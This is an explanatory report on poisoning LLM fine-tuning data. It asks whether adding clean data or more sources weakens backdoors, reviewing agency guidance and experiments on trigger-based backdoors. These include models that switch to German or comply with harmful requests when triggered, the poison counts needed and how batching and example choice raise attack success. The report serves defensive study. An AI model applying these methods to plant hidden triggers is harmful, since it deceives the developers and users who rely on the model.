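# Data poisoning in fine-tuning datasets, and whether drawing data from several sources reduces the risk

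## Fine-tuning, data poisoning and what counts as a separate source

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training examples to make an AI model behave as an attacker wants. It can happen at any stage of training, but fine-tuning, the later stage that adapts a model to a purpose, is an obvious concern because its datasets shape how the model behaves towards users and are often small enough for a few hundred bad examples to make up a significant share. Common advice is to use more data, more varied data and data from more sources, but these are separate changes that can have quite different effects on an attacker's chances of success.

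### Fine-tuning and its datasets

During pre-training, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller dataset to give it a task, a style or rules of conduct. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes pre-training data as raw internet text, large in quantity and low in quality, and fine-tuning data as smaller sets of carefully made examples.

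In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with the answer the model should give. In preference training, each example holds two answers to the same request, one marked as better, and training raises that answer's likelihood relative to the other's. OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommends supervised fine-tuning for jobs such as classification or keeping to a fixed format, and preference training for getting the tone of a chat right. It also describes a method in which the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. An attacker would tamper with the answer itself in supervised data, and with the mark showing which answer is better in preference data.

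Fine-tuning uses far less data than pre-training. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training for Olmo 3, a model whose makers published all of its training data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion tokens for all of Olmo 3's training after the base model, less than 1% as much. For SmolLM3, another open model, it reports 8 trillion tokens of pre-training and 37.5 billion afterward. The difference is larger for the Japanese model family LLM-jp-4. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, describe about 12 trillion tokens of earlier training followed by 5.41 billion tokens of supervised examples, or roughly one token for every 2,200.

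Fine-tuning datasets differ in size by a factor of more than 100,000, so a result about poisoning at one end of that range may not carry over to the other. Olmo 3's public instruction dataset holds 2,152,112 examples and its preference dataset about 260,000 pairs, according to *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026). A business adapting a model to one task may use far fewer. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the company is now winding down, requires at least 10 examples, and OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100 in *Supervised fine-tuning*. Google Cloud suggests starting with 100 in *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models*.

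### A harmless backdoor

Suppose a phone company fine-tunes a model on 1,000 customer questions with answers in English. Somebody has slipped in 250 examples in which the customer gives the name Michael and the answer is in German. After training, the model answers in German when a customer gives the name Michael and in English otherwise. The name is the trigger, the feature of the input that sets off the planted behaviour. The switch to German is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present.

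Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, used this same pairing of name and language, but their training answers were only lists of numbers. A model instructed to reply in German wrote the lists for users named Michael, and a filter kept only lists of integers, so the training data contained no German. The researchers then gave the fine-tuned model ordinary requests, such as telling a short story, with the name Michael, another name or no name in the prompt. Under some mixtures of data, the model answered Michael in German. A poisoned example can therefore teach a behaviour it doesn't display, so reading the examples may not be enough to catch it.

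The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour. If 200 test questions mention Michael and the model answers 180 of them in German, the attack success rate is 90%. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, write it as an average. In slightly simplified notation:

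ASR = (1/|T|) · Σ F(M(x)), summed over every x in T

Here T is the set of test inputs with the trigger, M is the trained model, and F scores each output 1 if it shows the planted behaviour and 0 if it does not. A change of language is close to a yes-or-no matter, but something like a hostile tone can score between 0 and 1. The attack success rate then depends partly on how the researchers chose to score the behaviour, which makes figures from different papers hard to compare.

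Besides a high attack success rate, the attacker wants the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent, because a model that answered everybody in German would soon be found out. Researchers therefore also measure performance on clean inputs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that agrees with a user's wrong guess whenever an odd phrase opens the prompt. A working backdoor of this kind has an attack success rate near 100%, while accuracy on ordinary questions is unchanged at about 88%, so a test made up only of ordinary questions would not reveal the backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, also check precision by using inputs that contain something similar to the trigger, which in the phone company's case might be Michelle.

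### The assumed attacker

From here on, this report assumes an attacker who can insert or alter a limited number of training examples and wants the model to look normal whenever the trigger is absent. Souly and colleagues make the same assumption. This attacker cannot tamper with the training code or the model's internal parameters. Fendley and colleagues call tampering with the training procedure "model poisoning" and distinguish it from data poisoning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also list direct editing of a model's parameters and the release of tampered add-ons for others to download, but they find that injecting training data is the most common assumption in the literature. Their survey distinguishes backdoors from a broader drift in which a model's safety behaviour shifts without a trigger, which even wholly benign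 examples can cause.

Several kinds of people could fill the role:

- a contractor who writes or rates answers
- a contributor to a public dataset (the sharing platform Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 of them)
- a user whose conversations a company later reuses, since OpenAI lists logged data among the suitable materials for fine-tuning
- a vendor that sells finished data, or an intruder in the vendor's systems

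It is still somewhat unclear how realistic this is. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of tampering with the public web. The experiments also favor the attacker in one respect. Fendley and colleagues point out that many papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can rehearse against it, whereas a contractor with access to one batch of examples would often have to guess what that procedure is.

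### Poison count and poisoning rate

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in a dataset, k. The poisoning rate is their share of all n training examples, k/n. The phone company's 250 poisoned examples are 25% of a dataset of 1,000. The same 250 would be 0.25% of a dataset of 100,000 and about 0.01% of one the size of Olmo 3's instruction set.

Dilution means adding clean examples so that poisoned ones make up a smaller share of the dataset. It lowers the rate of poisoned examples but not their count, whereas finding and deleting them lowers both. Dilution is a real defence if an attack's success depends on the rate. An attacker who needs to poison 25% of the data must supply 250 examples in a dataset of 1,000 but 25,000 in a dataset of 100,000, which few contractors could do unnoticed. If success depends on the count, 250 poisoned examples work about as well in the larger dataset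 as in the smaller one, so paying for 99,000 more clean examples adds little or no protection.

The same number of poisoned documents can make up very different shares of the training data. Souly and colleagues placed 250 poisoned documents in the pre-training data of models of several sizes. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold difference. These are percentages of tokens, and percentages of examples would differ if the poisoned texts were longer or shorter than the rest, so a percentage can mislead if its unit isn't stated.

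The number of poisoned examples in a dataset can differ from the number the model sees in training, because developers often repeat some examples and drop others. Liu and colleagues included a small collection of safety examples 16 times to give it extra weight, then trained on the whole dataset twice, so the model would have seen one poisoned example in that collection 32 times. They used only part of the available text from several larger collections, so the model might never have seen a poisoned example there. An attacker who could choose would prefer to poison the small collection, which the developers cared about most.

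### Three meanings of "diverse"

People who recommend diverse data may mean more examples, more varied content, or more independent sources. The three often increase together, but each can change without the others. In the table below, the phone company starts with one contractor who writes 1,000 questions and answers about billing.

| Training set | Examples | Subjects | Independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
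| One contractor writes about billing | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| The same contractor writes ten times as much | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| The same contractor covers billing, faults, returns and complaints | 1,000 | 4 | 1 |
| Five unconnected contractors each write 200 billing examples | 1,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Five public datasets cover five subjects, and one language model wrote every answer | 1,000 | 5 | 1 |

If the original contractor is the attacker, the change in the second row helps very little. The extra 9,000 examples dilute the poison only if they are clean, and the attacker is writing those too. The last row is the easiest to misjudge because the five datasets have different names, download pages and perhaps licences, but whoever controls the model that wrote the answers controls the answers in all five.

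A source is a party or channel that supplies training examples and could be compromised as a unit. Two sources are independent if the compromise of one does not make the compromise of the other more likely, or in symbols P(B compromised | A compromised) = P(B compromised). Independence depends on how the sources could be compromised, so it cannot be determined from the content of their data. Two contractors might write near-identical billing questions and be fully independent, while two who write about unrelated subjects might be dependent because they share an employer, a password system and a manager.

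The number of sources also depends on the attack. Two hundred freelancers on one annotation platform count as close to two hundred sources if the attacker bribes individuals, but as only one if the attacker breaks into the platform's server.

LLM-jp-4 is a real example close to the table's last row. Liu and colleagues list 19 collections of prompts for supervised fine-tuning, in English and Japanese, on subjects from school mathematics to safety. For most of them, a single model, OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b, wrote both the reasoning and the final answer. The same model then graded the results on five scales, and the team kept only examples with full marks on all five. It later scored the candidate answers from which the team built its preference pairs. The team had a sensible reason to rely on one model, because it accepted only models whose licences let it release everything openly.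 Nothing suggests that gpt-oss-120b carried a backdoor, but if it had, the behaviour could have entered through nearly every collection, and the same faulty model would have been grading the examples.

LLM-jp-4's prompts come from 19 collections, but its answers come from roughly one source, gpt-oss-120b. This arrangement offers some protection, because someone who had tampered with one collection would have reached only that collection's prompts, and would have lost direct control of the answers once gpt-oss-120b rewrote them.

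Public datasets that share origins cause a similar problem. *OpenDataArena*, a 2025 benchmark of fine-tuning datasets, describes most new open datasets as reworkings of existing ones or as the output of stronger models. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced the origins of 83 popular fine-tuning datasets and found a network of 430 datasets joined by 971 links. One collection of mathematics problems was a direct source for 19 others. A developer who combined several of those 19 would be getting that part of the material from a single source.

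Outright copying is less common than these links might suggest. Only 17 of the 83 datasets had more than 1% redundancy. Open-instruct-v1 had the most, at 46.48%, because its makers had included the same material by more than one route. This measure counts only exact matches of instruction, input and answer, so it misses datasets that reword another's questions or have a new model answer them. Nobody can say in general how much of a planted behaviour would survive such a rewrite.

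Counting sources properly requires provenance, the record of where each example came from and how it was changed. Developers usually discard much of this record when they pool data into one training set without tracking who supplied what. For public datasets, a usable record may never have existed. *Tracing the Roots*, for example, had to reconstruct its network with AI agents that read project notes, papers and blog posts.

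## Three views on whether more sources make a dataset safer

A developer who knows where a dataset came from still has to decide whether adding sources would make it safer. Official and industry guidance gives three different answers. The first is to add clean, varied data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. The second is to rely on a few suppliers that the developer can check properly, because every supplier gives attackers another way in. The third is that extra sources protect a model only if somebody compares them with one another.

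The main organisations giving advice each hold more than one of these views. All three appear in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. They also appear in advice from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for developers. This guidance contains reasoning and recommendations but very little experimental evidence.

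### Outnumbering the poison

The case for more data starts from the small size of fine-tuning datasets. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues AI risks and countermeasures for people who write technical standards. According to one entry, attackers can poison a model with fewer compromised examples during instruction tuning, a common form of supervised fine-tuning, because it needs relatively few examples. Anonymous crowdsourcing can add to the risk. The changes may also be too subtle for someone reading the dataset to notice, according to another entry.

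If a small dataset is easy to poison, a larger one ought to be harder to poison. The NSA and its partners draw this conclusion under the heading "Add more training data". They write that a model is harder to poison if it trains on more harmless data, as long as the poisoned examples are "small in number". The added data is meant to outnumber the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them.

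This is most plausible when the poison is a false statement. Suppose somebody slips 20 examples into the phone company's dataset saying that customers have 7 days to return a phone, when they have 30. Another 500 examples with the correct period would contradict the false ones, and a model trained on all of them should usually answer 30. The effect of 500 extra examples on the backdoor that makes the model answer Michael in German is less clear. If none of the new customers is called Michael, nothing in the new data contradicts the poison.

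The agencies seem to have had the false statement in mind. They list the advice under the risk of inaccurate information in training data, which they say people sometimes call disinformation, but not among their measures against deliberate attacks in general. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of its online guide to AI security, applies the advice more widely, as a control for every kind of data poisoning, including backdoors.

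The two texts are not independent endorsements, because the agencies' wording is nearly identical to OWASP's and OWASP's page is the only reference they give for it. The agencies also left out two warnings that are now on that page. One is that the model may forget harmless examples along with the poisoned ones, especially unusual examples. The phone company might have only five examples about closing the account of a customer who has died, and a large number of billing questions could outweigh those too. The other is overfitting, where a model learns the details of its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.

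Both texts suggest data augmentation, which means making new examples by slightly varying existing ones, as a way to get more clean data. This helps only a developer who already has some data known to be clean. The phone company's original dataset had 1,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned. If the company made nine variations of each of the 750 clean examples, it would have 7,500 clean examples, and the poisoning rate would fall from 25% to about 3%. But the company doesn't know which examples are clean. If it made nine variations of every example, it would have 10,000 examples, about 2,500 of them poisoned (unless the variations happened to remove the name Michael). The rate would still be 25%, and there would be ten times as many poisoned examples.

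OWASP also describes adding clean data later, by fine-tuning a poisoned model again to overwrite what it learned. In one version, called selective amnesia, the developer first trains the model on clean inputs with random labels, so that it forgets both its proper task and the backdoor, and then restores the proper task with correctly labelled examples. OWASP reports that this can work with clean data amounting to 0.1% of the original training set, and that the developer doesn't need to know the trigger. The only test it mentions is on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that is far simpler than the text a chatbot handles. If the result also held for language models, a small amount of trusted data would help more than its share of the dataset suggests.

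The argument for variety is somewhat separate. The NSA and its partners advise developers to make training data represent all the information relevant to a topic, to reduce statistical bias, meaning systematic errors from how the data was collected. They also warn that duplicates can cause overfitting. Gipiškis and colleagues add that synthetic data, which developers generate rather than collect, can supply more examples of an underrepresented group. This advice isn't about attackers, and it bears on poisoning only if attackers can exploit the accidental patterns in a narrow dataset, which is plausible but needs its own evidence.

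The catalogue also supports this view less than it first appears to. Gipiškis and colleagues describe risks and measures without recommending when to use them, and they don't propose a larger dataset as the remedy in their entry on instruction tuning. They list large-scale web scraping as a separate risk because it increases vulnerability to poisoning and because so much data is very hard to filter without losing a lot of good data. A dataset can therefore be vulnerable because it is small enough for a few examples to matter or because it is too large for anyone to check in full.

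### Relying on a few suppliers

People who prefer fewer sources point out that somebody has to produce any extra data. The NSA and its partners tell developers to "only use data from authoritative sources" as far as possible. Similarly, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in its guidance on AI supply chains, describes staying away from unknown sources as an easy precaution that can work well against poisoning.

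OWASP comes closest to stating the full reasoning. It says the risk that remains after a developer takes precautions depends partly on "the number and trustworthiness of suppliers", and also on how thoroughly the developer traces and verifies data and how quickly it can respond to a problem. A developer with a fixed budget has to trade these off. If each contractor writes 1,000 examples, a reviewer who can read only 1,000 can check all of one contractor's work, but only a fifth of the work of five.

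The number of suppliers may also be larger than it looks. In an example from OWASP, a developer uses a model fine-tuned on data from source X. The underlying model came from vendor A, which claims to have used data from sources Y and Z, and vendor B labelled the data from Z. Five parties had a chance to tamper with what the developer may think of as one model and one dataset. For some of them, the developer has only vendor A's word.

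Vassilev and colleagues likewise note that developers of large models collect text from a wide range of sources, and that the scale and diversity of this data give attackers many places to insert poisoned text. They extend the concern to instruction tuning and training on human feedback, where developers may deliberately recruit many people to make the dataset varied, and those people could also poison it.

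Web data can be a cheap entry point for an attacker. Some datasets are lists of links, and the content behind a link can change after the list's makers have checked it. An attacker who buys an expired web domain controls whatever the dataset's users download from it. The NSA and its partners report that buying enough domains to poison such a dataset often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. Those datasets were very large collections of images and captions, so the prices don't carry over to a fine-tuning dataset that a company commissions from contractors. But the attack shows that honest dataset makers can pass on poison from a source they no longer control.

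OWASP describes a similar trade-off in federated learning, where several organisations or devices train a model on their own data and send the resulting updates to a central server. It counts the more diverse data as a benefit, but notes that some of the many participants may be malicious. OWASP is less cautious in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in its list of the ten main risks for language model applications, where it includes federated learning among the techniques for limiting the effect of altered data. Both can be true, since a server might compare the updates it receives and reject odd ones, but without such a check, adding participants would mostly increase exposure to poisoning.

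That entry generally favours tighter control of sources. It describes the risk as particularly high with external data, and advises developers to vet data vendors rigorously and limit a model's exposure to unverified sources. It also recommends specific datasets for fine-tuning, though it gives accuracy, not security, as the reason. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP published a new edition of the list on August 4, 2026, which moved data poisoning from fourth place to fifth.

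In this advice, "verified" can refer to where data came from or to whether it is free of poison. The NSA and its partners recommend digital signatures, a tamper-resistant log of changes, and formal certificates in which suppliers state that their data contains no known poison. Signatures and logs establish who supplied an example and whether anybody changed it afterward, but not whether the supplier was honest. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that a checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes, can confirm that data matches what the source published but cannot reveal tampering before publication. A malicious contractor at the phone company could sign all 250 poisoned examples, and every signature would be valid. Afterward, the company could use the record to find and delete everything else that contractor wrote.

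If a developer relies on one supplier and that supplier is compromised, all of the data is compromised. People who favour few suppliers can answer that careful checking makes this unlikely, and they may be right. But OWASP concedes that developers often don't know everything about their suppliers and that decisions about trust are often a matter of probability.

### Comparing the sources

The NSA and its partner agencies recommend choosing trusted sources, but for text and images collected automatically from the web, they call judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". They recommend looking for consensus instead. For example, a developer might accept an image and its caption only when the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites to get a false caption accepted.

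More sources help here because the developer uses them to check each other. If the phone company merged the work of five contractors without comparing it, a malicious contractor could still plant a backdoor. If the company asked all five to answer the same questions, an answer in German would stand out beside four in English.

That would cost roughly five times as much per question, which makes the agencies' example harder to apply to fine-tuning. The same picture and caption may already be on many websites, but an answer that a contractor writes to order exists in only one place. Agreement between public datasets is very weak evidence that an example is safe if the datasets share an origin. The agencies advise removing duplicates and near-duplicates, but a developer who does this before checking for consensus will no longer know how many sources supplied an example.

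Developers can also compare models instead of examples, by training several on different parts of the data (an ensemble) and checking where their outputs disagree. The NSA and its partners reason that poison may affect only some of the models, leaving the majority accurate. OWASP recommends dividing the training set at random and ignoring any model whose output deviates from the rest, but warns that this becomes less effective as the number of poisoned examples grows. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes training models on different datasets, or on subsets of one, then investigating the data and perhaps removing it if the models differ greatly.

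How the developer divides the data can determine whether the models outvote a backdoor. Suppose five contractors each write 200 examples for the phone company, and one of them poisons 100. A random division into five parts would put about 20 poisoned examples in each part. If 20 were enough to plant the backdoor, all five models would answer Michael in German, and the company would see no disagreement. If the company instead trained a separate model on each contractor's work, all 100 poisoned examples would go to one model, and the other four would outvote it. The company can only divide the data this way if it has recorded who wrote each example.

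Ensembles have some theoretical support. Vassilev and colleagues list methods that divide training data into separate subsets and train a model on each, with a mathematical guarantee about how much poison the combined prediction can withstand. They also note that researchers designed most existing backdoor defences for image classifiers, and that applying robust training methods to very large models remains a challenge. Counting votes is easy with image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, but two language models can both give a customer good answers in different words, so somebody has to decide which differences count as disagreement.

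The Australian Cyber Security Centre says ensembles are relatively complex and need more resources, so they may not be practical when the risk is low. A small business that fine-tunes one model on a few hundred examples would have to split them among several models, and each model might then perform too poorly to be a useful check on the others.

### One document, three answers

The table shows where each piece of advice appears in the guidance from the NSA and its partners, and what has to be true for the advice to work.

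| Advice | Risk or setting it is listed under | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Add more clean data | Inaccurate information planted in training data | The poisoned examples are few and the added data is clean |
| Use authoritative sources | Data security in general | The developer can tell which sources deserve trust |
| Accept what many websites confirm | Data collected by crawling the web | The attacker cannot reach enough of the websites |
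| Combine several models | Deliberate attacks on machine learning | The poison affects only a minority of the models |

Much of the advice is for different situations, so it conflicts less than it appears to. Nobody can vet the owner of every website in a large crawl, so consensus may be the best available check. A company that commissions 1,000 examples can vet the people who write them. A developer who merges public fine-tuning datasets is in between, because each dataset has a named publisher but may contain material from many other people. This developer could follow the guidance and still not know whether adding another dataset would reduce the risk.

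Later guidance puts less weight on adding data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre published its supply chain advice in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. Its partners include the US, UK and New Zealand agencies listed in the earlier document, except the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The advice lists trusted sources and ensembles among its measures for protecting data, but not adding clean examples. It also recommends that developers prefer real data to generated data, which is in some tension with augmentation. The agencies may still hold their earlier view, because the document refers readers to further advice on AI data security. It leaves each organisation to decide which measures to prioritise.

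### The questions that divide them

The disagreement comes down to five questions, most of which experiments or mathematics can at least partly answer.

- Does clean data weaken poisoned examples? The advice to outnumber them depends on this. The agencies require the poison to be "small in number" without specifying whether they mean the poison count or the poisoning rate. The difference is crucial if, as Souly and colleagues found, a near-constant number of poisoned examples can be enough.
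- Can clean data make a backdoor stronger? Examples of normal behaviour without the trigger might teach a model more precisely when to misbehave. OWASP's warnings about forgetting and overfitting don't cover this possibility.
- Does variety remove unintended biases? More subjects and more writers might break up accidental patterns in the data, but they might also share the same patterns, and it is unclear how much this would hinder an attacker.
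- Do added sources raise or lower exposure? The answer depends on whether an attacker can succeed by compromising any one source or has to compromise several, and on how likely the sources are to fail together.
- Does comparing sources work for language models? The reasoning is sound when models choose between fixed labels, but a chatbot's answers are harder to put to a vote, and training several models may cost more than the protection is worth.

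## Does extra clean data weaken poisoned examples?

Extra clean data lowers the proportion of poisoned examples in a dataset, but it weakens their effect much less than that drop would suggest. In the most direct tests on language models, an attacker needed almost the same number of poisoned examples when there was a hundred times as much data. Some experiments did find that dataset size matters, and others found that the choice of poisoned examples can matter more than their number.

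### Holding the poison count fixed

A clear test of dilution keeps the number of poisoned examples fixed and varies only the clean data. Souly and colleagues published such tests for both pre-training and fine-tuning in October 2025. For pre-training, they built models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest got more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

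The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The backdoor tended to appear once a model had trained on a certain number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

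The main weakness of this design is that the bigger models were also trained on more data. If bigger models learn more from each example, that could hide a dilution effect. The extra runs with the two smaller models suggest that any dilution is small, but they cover only a fourfold difference in data.

A second set of experiments avoided this problem by using a single model, Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. When the researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far. They also started from copies saved early, midway and near the end of training. Each learned the backdoor after about four batches containing only poisoned examples, so earlier training on clean text gave no protection.

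The fine-tuning results are the most relevant to the phone company. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger was present. They increased the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000, with the poisoned examples randomly mixed in. The attack success rate rose with the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed with the amount of clean data. Results were similar for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. When the trigger was meant to make the model switch to German, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

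The researchers also searched for formulas that fitted these results, to see how much dataset size still mattered. For Llama, with poison count k and dataset size n, they found:

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

As k grows, 0.86^k shrinks towards zero, so n has less influence. According to the formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to succeed 80% of the time, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. If only the poisoning rate mattered, the attacker would need 3,000 in the larger dataset. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas could fit about as well, and that small changes to the data could produce a different one. The formula summarises their experiments reasonably well, but it may not hold for much larger or smaller datasets.

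### Why more data may not dilute a training step

Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, each based on the average correction from a batch of examples. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. In their experiments, attacks needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them, since the same examples then produced fewer steps. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why adding clean data does so little to weaken an attack.

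Suppose the phone company's dataset contains 50 poisoned examples and the company trains on it once, in batches of 20. If the dataset has 1,000 examples in total, training takes 50 steps, and about 32 of them include a poisoned example. If it has 100,000, training takes 5,000 steps, and about 50 of them include a poisoned example, because nearly every poisoned example is the only one in its batch. Whatever the size of the dataset, at least one-twentieth of each of those batches is poisoned. The larger dataset adds thousands of clean steps, but steps on customers with other names do little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned ones.

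*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits this account. Its main experiments used the whole dataset in every training step, which made the results easier to reproduce. The poison's share of each step then equals the poisoning rate, so extra clean data should weaken it. Doubling the clean data while keeping the same poisoned examples reduced the attack success rate to 0%. Training on the same data in small batches produced success rates as high as 71%, though results varied between runs. Developers normally train language models in batches, but someone who had tested only the first method would have concluded that dilution was a complete defence.

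Batch size may therefore matter more than dataset size. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to describe a piece of code in a sentence. With 10 poisoned examples in 10,000, the average attack success rate fell from more than 80% with one example per batch to less than 5% with 32. Larger batches also made the descriptions worse, drastically for one model. And they are not a reliable defence, because Souly and colleagues used batches of 32 for Llama and a few dozen poisoned examples were still enough for the attack to succeed.

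### Where size or share did matter

Wang and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a large enough dataset can stop a fixed number of poisoned examples from working. They put 20 poisoned examples, about what one compromised code repository might contribute, into datasets of 100,000 to 300,000 examples. Two of the models, CodeT5 and CodeT5+, usually learned the backdoor. When the trigger was the same line of code every time, the attack success rate stayed above 60% at all of these sizes. In the full dataset of 454,451 examples, it was 2% to 3%, and the highest rate for any kind of trigger was 14%. The third model, PLBART, never learned the backdoor in datasets of 100,000 or more.

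Wang and colleagues count the attack on the full dataset as a success. That is fair in that a clean model would almost never produce the planted sentence by chance, but an attacker who wanted a dependable backdoor would probably call it a failure. Their results also show that the poisoning rate alone is a poor guide to whether an attack will work. At a rate of 0.01%, the attack on CodeT5 and CodeT5+ never worked with 10,000 examples, one of them poisoned, but did work with 200,000, of which 20 were poisoned.

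An earlier result seems to be stronger evidence that the poisoning rate matters. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tested an attack on a two-stage form of preference training. A separate reward model first learns from human comparisons how to score answers, and the chatbot then writes its own answers and learns to get high scores. The attacker was an annotator who mislabelled some comparisons so that a trigger would make the chatbot comply with harmful requests of any kind. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to mislead the reward model, which scored the safer answer higher only about 43% of the time when the trigger was present, down from 73%. But the backdoor reached the chatbot reliably only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons.

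This threshold is limited evidence about dilution because Rando and Tramèr never changed the size of their dataset, in which 5% was about 2,100 comparisons. The attack might need 5% of any dataset, or about 2,100 comparisons regardless of the dataset's size, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

One comparison suggests that the poisoning rate matters, not just the total number of poisoned prompts seen in training. Two passes through data with 3% poison made the attack work, but less well than one pass with 5%, even though the two passes exposed the chatbot to more poisoned prompts in total (about 2,550 against 2,100). But the 5% dataset also had more distinct poisoned prompts, which could explain its advantage just as well.

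### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The table covers the experiments that changed the amount of clean data without changing the poison count.

| Experiment | Dataset size | Examples per batch | Effect of more clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, Llama, harmful requests | 1,000 to 100,000 | 32 | Very little |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo, switch to German | 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | Very little |
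| Wang and colleagues, CodeT5 and CodeT5+ | 100,000 to 454,451 | 1 | Attack usually works up to 300,000, then mostly fails |
| Muhamed and colleagues, whole dataset at each step | Twice the clean data | All | Attack fails |
| Muhamed and colleagues, small batches | Twice the clean data | A small part | Attack works in some runs |

The type of training probably explains much of the difference between Rando and Tramèr's result and the others. In supervised fine-tuning, the attacker supplies the answers that the model learns to give. In the two-stage method, the attacker can influence only the scores, and the chatbot has to produce harmful answers itself before the reward model can reinforce them. Rando and Tramèr also had a more ambitious goal, a backdoor that extends to new kinds of harmful request. Supervised fine-tuning alone on the same poisoned data did not achieve this. A backdoor for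 a single topic needed only 3% poison, even with the two-stage method.

Training length has a large effect on poisoning. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) put 100 poisoned examples into a fine-tuning dataset of about 5,000 to make a model judge any text containing a chosen name as positive. The model misjudged 21% of negative texts containing the name after two passes through the data, and 93% after ten. An attack that fails in a short training run may therefore succeed in a longer one without more poisoned examples.

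But training length doesn't explain why the attack on code models failed in the largest dataset, because those experiments normally used ten passes. It seems more likely that 20 poisoned examples were close to the minimum for these models, where a small change can decide the outcome. In datasets of 10,000, most attacks went from never working to working more than 80% of the time as the number of poisoned examples rose from three to nine. Chance may also have played a part, since with one kind of trigger, the attack's success rate on CodeT5 dropped to 10% at 250,000 examples and then recovered at 300,000.

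The effect of the type of clean data is harder to assess. In the Llama experiment, the extra clean data consisted of ordinary harmless requests. The clean examples that contrasted most closely with the poisoned ones were refusals of harmful requests without the trigger. Souly and colleagues always included equal numbers of these refusals and poisoned examples, so they did not test what would happen if a developer added thousands of refusals, or none.

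Their German experiment partly fills this gap. Every clean example was a question with an English answer, the same task as the poison, and adding more made little difference. The clean data for the code models also had the same task and format as the poison, so studies on both sides of the disagreement used clean data similar to the poison. Clarke and colleagues even found that such data can strengthen a backdoor.

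From these experiments, I estimate that diluting poisoned examples with clean data has a real but weak effect in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It could stop an attacker who has barely enough poisoned examples for the attack to work, but it would have little effect on one who has two or three times that minimum.

### Equal counts, very different results

Defenders can't turn any of these counts into a safe limit, because the same number of poisoned examples can have very different effects. For each of three planted behaviours, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with the same clean data, trigger and number of poisoned examples, changing only which examples carried the poison. Across the three behaviours, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. In one test, the attacker used four poisoned examples alongside 200 clean ones to make the model refuse harmless requests. Random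 sets of four had an average success rate of 4%, while the best set reached 78%. Four copies of the strongest example had no effect, so the examples apparently have to complement one another.

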